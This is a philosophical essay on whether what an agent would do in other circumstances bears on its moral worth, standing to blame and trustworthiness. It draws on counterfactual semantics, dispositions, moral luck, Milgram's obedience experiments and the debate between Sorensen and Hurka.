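# Whether what an agent would do in other circumstances counts toward its actual standing and trustworthiness

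## Dispositions, counterfactuals and the kinds of standing at issue

People judge one another by what they have done and also by what they would do. An employer asks a referee how a candidate would cope with a crisis they have never faced, and a voter wonders whether an honest councillor would stay honest in higher office. Philosophers use the term "counterfactual behaviour" for what an agent would do in circumstances other than the actual ones. They disagree about whether this behaviour is part of what the agent already is, and about how similar the imagined circumstances must be to the actual ones for it to count.

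Two treasurers, Maud and Peter, have each kept the accounts of a village cricket club for twenty years. Neither has ever stolen from the club or been short of money. If Peter fell badly into debt and had a month in which nobody would look at the books, he would steal from the club's savings. In the same position, Maud would sell her car. If neither ever falls into debt, their records will stay identical to the end. Do Maud and Peter differ now, when nothing has tempted either of them? If they do, should the difference change what anyone thinks of Peter?

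### What an agent would do

"If Peter fell into debt, he would steal" is a counterfactual conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts such sentences with ordinary conditionals, using the Kennedy assassination as an example. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, since Oswald seems to have acted alone. The first sentence is an ordinary conditional about what actually happened, which we may not know. Judgements about Peter's character need counterfactuals, which are about what would happen if things were different.

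The conditional of elementary logic is true whenever its "if" clause is false, so it can't capture claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. *Language and logic*, a set of lecture slides by Zucchi, illustrates this with two examples. It is true that the *Critique of Pure Reason* would have remained unfinished if Kant had died in 1778, but false that it would have remained unfinished if Marlene Dietrich had become a nun, since Kant would have finished it anyway. Both "if" clauses are false, so the conditional of elementary logic would make both claims true.

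The account from which most philosophers start comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, whose proposals Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, ranks as arguably the most important philosophical influence on current linguistic work on the subject. It uses possible worlds, a possible world being a complete way things could have been. Stalnaker's recipe was to take a world in which the "if" clause is true and which otherwise "differs minimally from the actual world", and then to check whether the rest of the sentence is true there. With A for the "if" clause and C for what follows:

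"If A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in the A-worlds most similar to the actual one.

A match lies unused in a kitchen drawer. If somebody had struck it this morning, it would have lit, because in the most similar worlds where somebody strikes it, the match is still dry, the kitchen still has air in it and chemistry is the same as here. The account leaves out worlds in which somebody first pumps the oxygen out of the kitchen, because they differ from the actual world more than the striking requires. But if we change the "if" clause to "if somebody had struck the match in a kitchen without oxygen", the nearest worlds that fit are ones without oxygen in the kitchen, and it is false that the match would have lit.

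The same is true of people. It can be true both that Peter would steal if he were in debt and that he would not steal if he were in debt and his daughter kept the books with him. So there are many facts about what Peter would do under pressure, one for each set of circumstances, and anyone who judges him by them has to say which circumstances they mean.

Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts differ over agents who are undecided. Stalnaker assumed that every "if" clause has exactly one closest world in which it is true. Lewis allowed ties and worlds that get closer without end, so he counted "if A were true, C would be" as true when some world with both A and C is closer than every world with A and without C. (He also counted it as true if there is no A-world at all.) Suppose nobody flips a fair coin. On Stalnaker's account, either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" is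 true, while on Lewis's neither is, because the heads-worlds and the tails-worlds are equally close. A treasurer such as Peter might be like the coin. If nothing about him now settles whether he would steal, then on Lewis's account it is false that he would and false that he wouldn't, and we can say only that he might.

The radical libertarians about free will whom Sorensen (2014) discusses in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth* go much further. They hold that there are no truths about what anyone would freely do in circumstances that never arise. If they are right, Maud and Peter do not differ in any free choice they would make, and the puzzle mostly disappears. Sorensen finds this position implausibly strong. A more moderate libertarian can accept that only some of these truths exist, in which case we can still say some things about Peter.

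Critics of the similarity account doubt, among other things, that anyone can say which similarities matter. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025) argues for replacing it with an account based on conditional chances, but concedes that philosophers agree on the similarity account "to an unusual extent".

On the similarity account, a possible world is near if it differs little from the actual one and remote if it differs greatly. A world where Peter's roof falls in and he has to borrow is near. A world where Mother Teresa is a sadistic torturer, Sorensen's example, is remote. The account can handle a strange "if" clause as readily as an ordinary one, because it uses the most similar world where the clause is true, however remote that world is. We can therefore use it to say what Peter would do as a guard in a death camp, supposing there is a fact of the matter. But the semantics of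 "would" does not settle whether his conduct there should matter to the cricket club. Sorensen makes a similar point about metaphysics in general, that a theory of what possible worlds are does not entail a theory of whether they matter morally.

### What an agent is disposed to do

To explain how Peter could be different now, philosophers turn to dispositions. A disposition is a property that an object or agent has now, because of which it would respond in a certain way to certain conditions. The standard example is fragility. A wine glass that sits in a cupboard for a century until somebody melts it down was fragile the whole time, though it never broke. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing in an object's actual behaviour is necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Two objects can differ through merely possible behaviour,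 which the entry calls "a mysterious way for objects to differ", and Maud and Peter present the same mystery about people.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Rudolf Carnap tried to explain words like "soluble" without appealing to merely possible behaviour. His rule was that if a thing is put in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This works well enough for sugar in tea, but it leaves open whether a lump that stays dry is soluble. Carnap accepted this, but many others did not. A similar rule for "honest" would leave open whether Maud, or any other untempted treasurer, is honest.

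Later philosophers, Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among them, went over to counterfactuals. The result was the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to respond R to C if and only if x would R if C occurred.

If x is a wine glass, R is breaking and C is a sharp knock, then the glass is disposed to break when knocked if and only if it would break if somebody knocked it. On the similarity account, it would break if it does so in the most similar worlds in which somebody knocks it. It does break in those worlds, so the glass in the cupboard is fragile today. Lewis's own wording, quoted in Barack and Jaegle's *Extended Intelligence* (2022), attaches a time to the disposition. The time matters with people, since Peter may have acquired his weakness only at fifty.

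The analysis has known exceptions, mostly cases where something interferes between the condition and the response. Philosophers have mostly reacted by refining the analysis, and even those who reject it accept that dispositions and counterfactuals are closely connected.

A more important difficulty for judging character is that words for dispositions often leave out the relevant conditions. "Fragile" presumably means that the glass would break if knocked, but it doesn't specify how hard, or whether twisting counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conventional dispositions, named by ordinary words like "fragile" or "soluble", from canonical ones, which specify both the condition and the response. Nearly all words for character are conventional. "Honest" doesn't specify how much debt Peter's honesty must withstand, for how long, or with what chance of his being caught.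 Much of any disagreement about whether Peter is honest will therefore be about which conditions count.

The disposition may also not belong to Peter alone. Barack and Jaegle argue that intelligence, which they take to be a disposition to perform tasks successfully, belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which are disposed to light a bulb when properly connected, although no single part or pair has that disposition. Their argument concerns success at tasks, and extending it to honesty would take further work, but a treasurer's honesty could work the same way. Suppose a third treasurer leaves the money alone only because the bank requires two signatures on every cheque. The disposition to leave it alone seems to belong to the treasurer and the bank's rule together.

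Leaving such cases aside, the simple conditional analysis answers the opening question by implying that Maud and Peter do differ now. Peter is disposed to take the club's money when in debt and unwatched, and Maud is not. Presumably something in his present make-up accounts for this, much as the structure of the glass accounts for its fragility. That leaves the other question, whether the difference should change what anyone thinks of him.

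### Part of the property, or only a sign of it

An agent's counterfactual behaviour can be relevant in two ways to whether it has a property such as trustworthiness. The behaviour is constitutively relevant if it is part of what makes it true that the agent has the property, and evidentially relevant if it is only a sign that the agent has the property and something else makes it true.

Suppose we ask whether Peter is a worse man than Maud. On the constitutive reading, he is worse partly because he would steal. On the evidential reading, he is worse, if at all, because of something already going on in him, such as a low regard for the club's members, and knowing that he would steal might reveal this. If we already knew everything about Peter's actual thoughts, motives and deeds, learning that he would steal would add nothing to the case against him on the evidential reading. It would still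 add something on the constitutive reading, because that fact itself counts against him.

The dispute stalls when the parties do not notice which of these they are talking about. One member of the club protests that nobody can know what Peter would do, and that twenty clean years are the best guide anyone has. Another replies that he *would* steal, and that this makes him a bad treasurer, whatever the books look like. Both could be right, because the first is talking about evidence and the second about what makes a treasurer bad. Neither will persuade the other by telling more stories about Peter's good record or insisting further on the hypothetical theft.

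Sorensen finds the confusion on both sides of the debate over praise and blame. One argument is that only conduct under standardised conditions shows how good a person is, just as a driving test shows how well someone drives better than a given day's traffic does. The comparison is attractive as a claim about evidence. As a claim about what driving ability consists in, it implies that today's collisions have nothing to do with how well the driver drives, which is hard to believe. An opposing argument is that we give actual conduct extra weight only because we know most about it. Sorensen tests this by stipulating perfect knowledge of what the agent would do in other circumstances, and reports that the preference for actual conduct survives. Readers whose preference does not survive can conclude that it was about evidence.

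Stalnaker (1968) described a puzzle that had long bothered empiricists. Claims about unrealised possibilities need empirical support, yet "the investigator can gather evidence only in the actual world". We can learn what Peter would do only from things that have happened, such as how he behaved over a disputed raffle. A suspicious committee could also tempt him by leaving a cash box open in the pavilion. If Peter takes the money, the theft is actual conduct and he has to answer for it. It is also evidence of what he would do with the savings account, and the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two situations seem to Peter.

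### Four properties that can come apart

"What anyone thinks of Peter" covers several different judgements, and what holds for one of them may not hold for another.

Moral worth is how much praise or blame an agent deserves for its motives and acts, regardless of how much it receives. Sorensen imagines two men, Xavier and Yves, who each see a drowning toddler, are moved to help and pull the child out. Xavier would have done the same in every nearby variation on the scene, but Yves would not have done so in any of them. Sorensen expects most of us to think Xavier the worthier of the two. Anyone who thinks that only actual motives earn credit will resist this appeal to intuition. But it captures the worry about Peter, who may owe his good name to circumstantial luck, which is luck in the moral tests an agent faces. A related problem arises for single actions. On one popular theory, a right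 action is praiseworthy if and only if the agent performs it in response to the reasons that make it right. Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, objects that this does not adequately capture *how* praiseworthy the action is. The paper's title suggests that counterfactual motives may help determine this.

Standing to blame is a person's entitlement to blame another for a particular wrong. Suppose the treasurer of the next village's club steals to pay off a debt. Maud can condemn him without awkwardness. It is less clear that Peter can, even though Peter has stolen nothing and the thief deserves the same blame whoever voices it. Standing also varies with the wrong, so Peter might lack standing to condemn an embezzler but still have it to condemn a hit-and-run driver.

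To have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake, so that others can wrong one. Peter has full moral status, and his weakness for the club's savings does not reduce it. If unrealised behaviour bears on moral status, it bears on whether a being has that status at all. Philosophers have proposed dispositional analyses of mental states, on which believing or wanting something is at least partly being ready to respond in certain ways. If such an analysis is correct and moral status requires a mind, then responses that never occur could help determine whether a being has moral status, regardless of how well it behaves.

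Finally, a trustworthy person is someone who deserves to be relied on to do what she ought. Being relied on is not enough, since a burglar may rely on the night watchman to fall asleep without that making the watchman trustworthy. There is an obvious case for counting what Peter would do in other circumstances, because the club has to think about next year, when the debt may arise. The likelihood of those circumstances also seems to matter, since the committee can safely leave Peter in charge of the cricket money if he would steal only for ten million pounds.

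These judgements address different concerns, so a conclusion about one does not carry over to the rest. Desert is about what Peter has to answer for, and arguably he need not answer for a theft he never committed. Trust is about what others can safely entrust to him. A sensible person could hold all at once that Peter deserves no blame, that he is in no position to condemn the thief in the next village, that he has the same claim to decent treatment as everybody else, and that the club should find another treasurer. The fact that Peter would steal can also bear on these judgements in different ways. It might be part of what makes him untrustworthy but only evidence of his moral worth.

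Views differ on which unrealised conduct counts, and how much. On one view, extreme circumstances are the truest test because they reveal what the agent was all along. On another, which Sorensen defends for moral worth, what an agent would have done counts, but what the agent actually does counts most. On a third, the relevant-similarity restriction, behaviour in other circumstances counts only if those circumstances resemble the actual ones in the respects that matter to the judgement.

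## The view that extreme circumstances reveal what an agent is

Maud and Peter have identical records partly because honesty has always been in their interest. It has kept them their friends at the club and saved them from having to fake receipts. An honest treasurer would keep clean books, but so would one who merely had no reason to steal. To tell the two apart, we have to consider circumstances in which honesty and self-interest conflict, and the conflict is sharpest when a great deal is at stake. This is the main reason for thinking that extreme circumstances are the truest test of what an agent is.

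In *Groundwork* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant raises a similar worry about good conduct in general. He argues that experience cannot supply a single certain example of someone acting purely from duty. What a person does may match what duty commands while a hidden impulse of self-love is the real cause, and moral worth depends on the inner principle, which nobody can see. He adds that a cool observer will sometimes doubt whether there is any true virtue in the world. In a later note, he says that an upright act done under the greatest temptations, with no thought of advantage, eclipses any similar act motivated even slightly by other incentives.

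On one reading of Kant, these thoughts amount to a test. If a man we think courageous would not show courage in some extreme situation, he does not have the virtue now and never did. By this test, Peter already lacks honesty before the debt arrives, just as a roof that lets in heavy rain was already unsound during the dry summer. Philosophers who think that an honest person need only be likely to act honestly will find this standard much too high.

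Kant gives a reason for the high standard in a later book, *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*. He argues that whether someone is good or bad depends on which of two incentives, morality or their own happiness, they make the condition of the other. A good person pursues happiness only if morality allows it, and a bad person obeys morality only if it does not require giving up too much happiness. The bad person may still behave faultlessly, because honesty is usually in their interest. Many people therefore congratulate themselves on avoiding offences they see in others, when only inability, temperament, upbringing or the accidents of time and place kept them from doing the same. Kant thinks they deserve no credit for any of these.

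On this view, Peter already follows a rule such as "leave the club's money alone unless you badly need it". He follows it every week as he balances the books, and debt would only make it visible. The theft he would commit would then be evidence of the rule, and the rule itself would make him a worse man than Maud. This helps answer the complaint that nobody should think less of Peter for something that never happens. But Kant's defender still has to show that Peter has the rule now, because debt might instead frighten him into a way of thinking that he does not have today.

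### The argument from luck

Kant's remark about time and place anticipates a modern argument about blame. Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, quotes its best-known example, which comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Had the Nazis never taken over Germany, a man who served as a concentration camp officer might have lived peacefully and hurt nobody. Another German, who did live peacefully in Argentina, might have become such an officer if business had not taken him abroad in 1930. The two men have had different circumstantial luck. The argument that they are equally to blame goes like this:

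1. The officer deserves blame for what he freely did in the camp.
2. The emigrant would freely have done the same if he had stayed in Germany.
3. He left on business, and had no control over the fact that leaving would spare him the camp.
4. Things outside people's control cannot make one person deserve more blame than another.
5. So the emigrant deserves as much blame as the officer.

Most people will object that the emigrant hasn't done anything. Michael Zimmerman accepts this but keeps the conclusion, by separating how much blame a person deserves from what the person deserves it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* illustrates the distinction with a murderer and someone who attempts murder and fails. Only the murderer is responsible for a death, but both could be equally blameworthy. In Zimmerman's own example, an assassin named George shoots his target, while Georg,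 who is otherwise just like him, can't take the shot because a truck blocks his view. Zimmerman thinks Georg is as culpable as George, because Georg would freely have killed his target if the truck had not been there.

Zimmerman holds that luck in a person's circumstances does not change how much blame they deserve. If two judges would each accept a bribe but only one is ever offered one, they deserve the same degree of blame, although the judge who gets no offer has no bribe to be blamed for. Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case against Moral Luck*, also oppose the idea that luck makes a moral difference in such cases. Hartman disagrees, arguing in *Accepting Moral Luck* that the judge who takes the bribe is more blameworthy than his equally corrupt colleague.

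Unlike the judge and the emigrant, Georg has gone out to kill a man, so there is plenty to blame him for in his actual conduct and intentions. The judge who never receives an offer may never have thought about bribes, and the emigrant has no plan to hurt anyone. If we blame them as much as their counterparts, we do so entirely for how they would have responded. Someone who finds it obvious that Georg is as bad as George therefore need not conclude that the judge and the emigrant are as bad as their counterparts.

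The argument also works only if the emigrant *would* have served in the camp, but Nagel says only that he might have. If nothing about the emigrant settles what he would have done, the second premise is false on Lewis's account of counterfactuals.

Isserow points out that even when the premise is true, it can be true for two different reasons. Both men may already have the same flaw, perhaps a readiness to give in to intimidating authorities, which only the officer has occasion to show. Or life under the Nazis may have made the officer a worse man than he was in 1930, and would have done the same to the emigrant. The argument from luck is much more persuasive in the first case. If the emigrant could have served in the camp only after years of propaganda had changed his values, then the imagined officer is someone he would have become, and tells us little about the man living in Argentina.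 A fair version of the extreme test must therefore consider what people would do with the characters they have now.

### What people do under pressure

The argument from luck leaves open how many people resemble the emigrant, but experiments in social psychology seemed to show that a great many do.

The most famous examples are the obedience experiments Stanley Milgram conducted at Yale University between 1960 and 1963. Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, concentrates on a version that Milgram described in 1974. A volunteer who believes he is helping with a study of memory sits at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The experimenter tells him to give a man in the next room a stronger shock after each wrong answer. The man is an accomplice and receives no shocks, but the volunteer hears recordings of him complaining about his heart, withdrawing his consent at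 150 volts and later screaming. After 330 volts, the volunteer hears nothing more from him. If the volunteer objects, the experimenter gives up to four prompts to continue, and ends the session if he still refuses. Of the 40 participants, 80% went to at least 225 volts and 65% went to 450.

In Milgram's 1963 study, the man in the next room did not protest until the shocks reached 300 volts, and every participant went that far. The philosopher Gilbert Harman emphasized this result, and according to *Indispensability of Character* (2001), Milgram's experiments were his main support for suggesting that virtuous character is an illusion. Vranas replies that going to 300 volts was arguably not a serious wrong when nobody had protested, so the study does not show that everybody fails.

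A common doubt is whether the participants believed the shocks were real. In a follow-up questionnaire, about 80% said they had been certain or highly confident that the man was in pain. Since 80% of participants went to at least 225 volts, Vranas multiplies the two figures and concludes that about 64% both believed in the shocks and went at least that far. The calculation assumes that doubters obeyed as often as believers did. If all the doubters obeyed, which is the least favourable assumption, the figure drops to 60%, still a majority, but only 45% both believed in the shocks and went to 450 volts.

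Later researchers found high rates of obedience in several other countries, including Australia, Germany, Jordan and Spain. Eight of the nine studies that included both men and women found no significant difference between the sexes. The set-up made more difference. When participants had to force the man's hand onto a metal plate, the share who went to 450 volts fell from 65% to 30%.

Other experiments concern failures to help. Bibb Latané and John Darley had participants overhear what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure and asking for help. Most of those who thought several others could also hear it did not help. In "From Jerusalem to Jericho" (1973), Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway, and the students in a hurry were much less likely to stop. Being late is not an extreme circumstance, so the result suggests that small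 pressures can have large effects.

The Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971 is weaker evidence. Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and Vranas cites Zimbardo's report that every guard was abusive at some point. But there were only twelve guards, the organisers had told them they wanted to simulate a prison, and most said afterwards that they had been playing a role. In a later study for the BBC with different procedures, the guards failed to impose their authority and the prisoners eventually overcame them. In a 1966 experiment, 21 of 22 nurses set out to give a patient an obviously excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug because a supposed doctor had told them to by telephone. A later study failed to replicate this, but its nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues.

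People can also behave much better than these experiments suggest. In one study, students walked past a laboratory just as a technician appeared to electrocute himself. All but one of them helped, and about 71% of the helpers themselves pulled him away from the wires. In another, a stranger on a beach asked the person next to her to watch her things, and a thief then took her radio. All ten people who had agreed chased and stopped the thief. When the stranger had asked only for a light, 4 out of 36 people did.

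### Vranas on wars and plagues

Vranas uses both kinds of experiment to argue that most people are "fragmented", meaning that they do or would behave deplorably in an indefinitely large and varied range of situations, and admirably in another such range. He argues that fragmented people, and therefore most of us, are neither good nor bad nor in between. He thinks conduct in extreme situations counts, but he does not conclude that most people are secretly bad.

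Vranas explains why a fragmented person is not just middling by comparing them to a lake with many hot areas and many cold ones, which has no overall temperature, mild or otherwise. His more formal argument starts from the premise that if each of two people behaves much better than the other in many situations, neither is the better person overall. He compares a fragmented person with a bad person who behaves deplorably wherever the fragmented one behaves admirably, and neutrally everywhere else. By the premise, the fragmented person is not better than the bad one. But any good or middling person is better than any bad one, so the fragmented person is neither good nor middling. A similar comparison with a good person shows that the fragmented person is not bad either. The argument implies that a dictator who murders millions is not bad if he also behaves admirably in enough varied situations,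 which Vranas admits is counterintuitive.

Vranas also has to get from "most people behave badly in each of these situations" to "most people behave badly in many of them", which does not follow automatically, because different people might fail each time. In an appendix he proves a lower bound. Suppose that on average a share *p* of people behave deplorably in each of a very large number of situations. Let *k* be the average share of those situations in which the people who often behave deplorably do so. Then:

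share of people who behave deplorably in many situations ≥ roughly *p*/*k*

He estimates *p* at 82% and *k* at 91%, which gives about 90%. The same reasoning gives 81% for admirable behaviour. At least 71% of people must then belong to both groups, since 90 + 81 − 100 = 71.

The proof is sound, but its inputs are weakly supported. The 82% is the average of 64% from Milgram and 100% from the twelve prison guards, and the value for *k* is the midpoint between 82% and 100%. Without the prison experiment, the same method gives 59%. If we also drop the midpoints and allow that the same people might fail every time, the guaranteed minimum falls to 33%. Vranas's "most people" therefore depends on some generous guesses. It also requires generalizing from a few experiments to an indefinitely large range of situations.

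Vranas argues that what a person would do in a war or a strange experiment can count against them, because the relevance of behaviour depends on how significant it is, not on how ordinary the situation is. Wars and plagues are rare, but what people do in them can reveal more than their everyday habits. Vranas accepts that some extreme situations excuse people, and does not count wrongs with an adequate excuse. Betraying one's country under torture may be excusable, but torture is no excuse for someone who would do it gladly. Likewise, if a parent would inexcusably leave his children to die in a fire, that counts against his goodness even if there is never a fire.

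This is a claim about character, which Vranas separates from blame. He grants that people may be responsible only for what they actually do. Someone who would be a coward in every dangerous situation but one is not brave. But if that situation is the only danger he ever faces, and he acts heroically in it, he may deserve a medal. Similarly, Peter might be less than a good man without deserving any blame for a theft. Zimmerman's conclusion about the emigrant needs a further argument, which Vranas does not offer.

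Vranas also asked 32 introductory psychology students to suppose they had learned for certain that their best friend would treat them very badly in some very unlikely situation, such as a flood, a plague, a war or a strange psychological experiment. The friend might, for example, refuse to help when helping would take little effort, and the students were to assume that the severity of the situation was not a sufficient excuse. Twenty-six students (81%) said this was relevant to their assessment of the friend's moral character, and about half of those 26 said it was more relevant than the friend's always behaving admirably in everyday life.

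The sample is small. Even if it were random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, and psychology students may not be typical of other people. The wording also made "yes" an easy answer, since it ruled out the excuse people would naturally offer for a friend in a plague. More importantly, calling the extreme case "relevant" is a weak claim. Only about 13 of the 32 put it above everyday conduct, so most did not endorse the view that extreme circumstances are the truest test. The survey also does not show whether those who said "yes" thought the imagined refusal was itself a flaw or took it as a sign that the friend did not care much about them now.

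### If nearly everyone fails

In *Religion*, Kant quotes a member of the English Parliament who said that every man has his price. Kant says that if every virtue could give way to some temptation, then everyone is a sinner. Should we conclude that virtue is extremely rare, or that tests by temptation measure something other than virtue?

One reason to be suspicious of this view is that almost anyone will fail at least one test if given enough of them. Suppose Maud has a 90% chance of passing each of twenty unrelated tests of honesty. Her chance of passing all twenty is about 12%. If one failure is enough to show that she was never honest, the verdict depends as much on the number of tests as on Maud. Vranas avoids this problem by requiring failures across many varied situations, but it remains for the reading of Kant on which a single failure is decisive.

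The size of the situational effects is another reason to doubt this view. On the beach, a stranger's request raised the proportion of people who stopped the thief from 11% to 100%. Neither figure seems likely to show what those people are really like, since each shows how they respond under one set of conditions. We would need an argument for treating one set as more revealing than the other. People also fail such tests for reasons that have little to do with greed or cruelty. Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and protested as they went on pressing the switches. Their failure was serious, but it may have been mainly a failure to stand up to a confident experimenter.

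A defender of the extreme test can reply that being so easily moved is the flaw. If someone's decency depends on who is giving the orders, it was always conditional, and we had not yet seen the conditions under which it fails. The fact that most people fail does not show that the test is unfair, since most people could lack a virtue just as most lack perfect pitch. And about a third of the participants in the Milgram study of 1974 did refuse to go on to the end, under the same pressure from the same experimenter.

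I think the reply succeeds against the charge that the test is unfair, but it doesn't show that *extreme* circumstances are special.

 

If the flaw is being decent only under some conditions, then a hurried walk past a doorway can expose it as well as a concentration camp can. The advantage of extreme circumstances is that passing the test tells us a great deal, since someone who stays honest despite enormous personal loss is very unlikely to be honest only because it benefits them. Failing tells us less, because panic and confusion can defeat people who care about doing right. This nearly reverses the view that a single failure proves the virtue was never there.

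Suppose Maud would sell her car rather than rob the club, but would steal ten million pounds if nobody could ever find out. On the strict reading of Kant, she is not honest and never has been. If everyone has a price, then no treasurer is honest, and the word no longer distinguishes Maud from Peter. But Kant allows for a different standard in a footnote to *Religion*. He says that nobody can be partly good and partly bad when judged by pure reason, but that a human judge who goes by experience can find people good in some respects and bad in others. The club can still prefer Maud to Peter by that second standard.

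## The view that actual conduct counts most

Sorensen defends a theory of moral worth on which what a person actually does matters most, although what they would have done still counts for something. Kant distrusts a clean record because it can hide the rule a person really follows. But if Peter balances the books for forty years and never takes a penny, it seems odd to treat those years as merely hiding a theft that never happens.

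### Five positions and three claims

Sorensen groups near possible worlds into "situations", so that the worlds in each situation differ only in morally trivial ways. Take Oskar Schindler, the German factory owner who saved hundreds of his Jewish workers from the Nazis. Worlds in which he bribed officials with different bottles of wine belong to the same situation, while those in which he never learned that the Nazis were murdering children belong to a different one. His motives were robust if he would have tried to rescue his workers in many situations.

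Sorensen distinguishes five positions on which situations count toward moral worth, and sorts them using three claims:

1. The actual situation counts for something.
2. It counts more than any other single situation.
3. At least one other situation counts for something.

| Position | What counts toward moral worth | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Actualism | Only the actual situation | Yes | Yes | No |
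| Moderate Actualism | All count, the actual one more than any other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalism | All count equally | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moderate Possibilism | All count, but at least one other counts more than the actual one | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong Possibilism | Only situations that are not actual | No | No | Yes |

The claims do not distinguish Equalism from Moderate Possibilism, but if the second claim is true, both positions are false. Sorensen accepts all three claims, which leaves only Moderate Actualism.

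Strong Possibilism sounds absurd, but the comparison with driving tests supports it if we take the comparison to mean that we should judge people only by what they would do under standard conditions. Sorensen replies that someone's malicious cruelty today would then have no bearing on their moral worth. The comparison may still appeal to people who think that moral worth depends on more than actual conduct, but their view does not imply that actual conduct counts for nothing. The comparison also leaves open whether the standard test for a treasurer should include a debt, a war or neither.

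### Whether actual conduct counts more

Sorensen's first case for the second claim compares Schindler with Julius Madritsch, who also owned a factory with Jewish workers. Sorensen writes that Madritsch might have attempted a rescue in easier circumstances but did not actually attempt one, and so deserves less praise.

This is wrong about Madritsch. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, he and his manager Raimund Titsch asked the authorities to let them start another factory to save their workers from deportation. The authorities refused, but the two men sent about 100 workers to Schindler's factory. Yad Vashem recognised both men as Righteous Among the Nations in 1964. Its teaching material adds that in the end Madritsch believed he could do no more. The comparison is therefore between two rescuers, Schindler and Madritsch, and Schindler saved more people.

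Sorensen acknowledges that real cases also have a more general weakness. Jeffrey Wigand publicly exposed wrongdoing by tobacco companies. We may admire him because he did so, or because he would have done so in more situations than most people. To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which people differ only in what they actually do.

Sorensen therefore imagines Veronica and Wendy, who are both near a drowning toddler but cannot see the child through the trees. The wind is equally likely to blow in either of two directions, one of which would reveal the child to Veronica and the other to Wendy. It reveals the child to Veronica, who saves it, and Wendy never learns that anyone was in danger. Wendy would also have rescued the child if she had seen it, but Sorensen thinks Veronica deserves more praise. To check that this is not just because a child survived, Sorensen replaces the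 toddler with a large doll that anyone would have mistaken for a child. Veronica then saves nobody, but Sorensen still ranks her higher because she actually had the motive to rescue.

Zimmerman distinguishes what people deserve blame for from how much blame they deserve, which suggests another explanation. Only Veronica can be praised for a rescue, but she and Wendy might still deserve the same degree of praise. Someone who accepts this can agree that only Veronica has done something admirable but deny that she is the better person.

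It may also seem unfair for the wind to make Veronica more praiseworthy. Cicero, setting out a Stoic view, held that a helmsman who wrecks his ship through incompetence is equally at fault whether it was carrying gold or straw. Sorensen replies that it is hard to see how we could remove luck's influence entirely. Even if we counted all situations equally, people would still owe much of their character to luck. So it is reasonable to tolerate some luck, but it isn't obvious that this should include luck in which way the wind blows.

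Sorensen also argues from how people develop good motives. Someone usually has to be moderately kind before becoming deeply kind, and we value moderate kindness partly because it makes the possible deep kindness actual. Sorensen concludes that actual good motives must be worth more than possible ones. But we can prefer a world with more actual kindness without thinking that an actually kind person deserves more credit than someone who would have been just as kind in other circumstances.

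The objection that actual conduct seems weightier only because we know more about it applies here too. In real life, we could watch Veronica jump into the water but only guess about Wendy. Sorensen answers that the preference for actual conduct remains even when we suppose perfect knowledge.

This is weak evidence against the objection. Sorensen is reporting one philosopher's reaction, and people might keep discounting guesses out of habit even when told to stop, just as they may flinch from a spider they know is harmless. The case of Veronica and Wendy does help, because it stipulates what both women would do, so anyone who still ranks Veronica higher needs an explanation other than ignorance about Wendy. An experiment could test the objection further by varying how certain people are about what Wendy would do and checking whether Veronica's lead shrinks as their certainty grows.

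### Judging a single act

Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, gives a stronger argument for focusing on actual conduct. Suppose you see a man kick a dog just for the pleasure of hurting it. You would call the kick vicious without first asking whether he is disposed to kick dogs in similar circumstances. Or suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. A military committee would be obnoxious to refuse him a medal for bravery because he might have acted out of character.

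Hurka argues against Aristotle, who held that an act is virtuous only if it comes from a "firm and unchangeable character". Like the British philosopher W. D. Ross, Hurka thinks an act is virtuous because of the agent's motive at the time. On this view, a virtuous disposition is a disposition to have such motives and act on them.

We still praise the soldier after learning that he was usually timid, so we are not praising his act merely as good evidence of a brave character. Similarly, we can tell a friend "That was uncharacteristically generous of you" without contradicting ourselves. To the objection that out-of-character motives tend to be shallow, Hurka answers that a timid soldier can care deeply enough about his comrades to die for them, while a stable motive may be weak if nothing stronger ever opposes it. The depth of a motive is a fact about the motive at the time, and a stable character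 is only a sign of it.

Critics reply that we cannot understand a motive without understanding something about the person. In *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, Luvisotto and Roessler imagine a committee that awards the sergeant the medal but adds that it does not mean to imply he is a brave soldier. This sounds almost as strange as refusing him the medal. They also suppose that we know the man who kicked the dog and have never seen any viciousness in him. We would probably wonder whether he felt threatened by the dog or whether we had misjudged him.

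Luvisotto and Roessler argue that explaining an action by the agent's reasons can involve her character. Suppose a lecturer accepts a job with a higher salary and more teaching. The salary explains why she might accept, but the teaching would have explained a refusal equally well. To understand why the salary mattered more to her, we may need to know that she is slightly greedy. Luvisotto and Roessler reject what they call a "monolithic" view of character, so even weak or temporary greed is enough for this explanation.

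Hurka could accept much of this. The man's character is still evidence of his motive, including whether he felt threatened. But once we are certain that he kicked the dog for pleasure, the kick seems vicious whatever he is usually like.

Ali (2020) argues in *Manifestations of Virtue* that we cannot even identify a good motive without appealing to dispositions. Suppose the Roman emperor Caligula tells a joke because he wants to make someone laugh, but wants this only because laughing will cause the listener terrible pain. The desire to make someone laugh does move him, but he deserves no praise. He would not have told the joke if laughing were painless, which reveals that his motive was not a good one.

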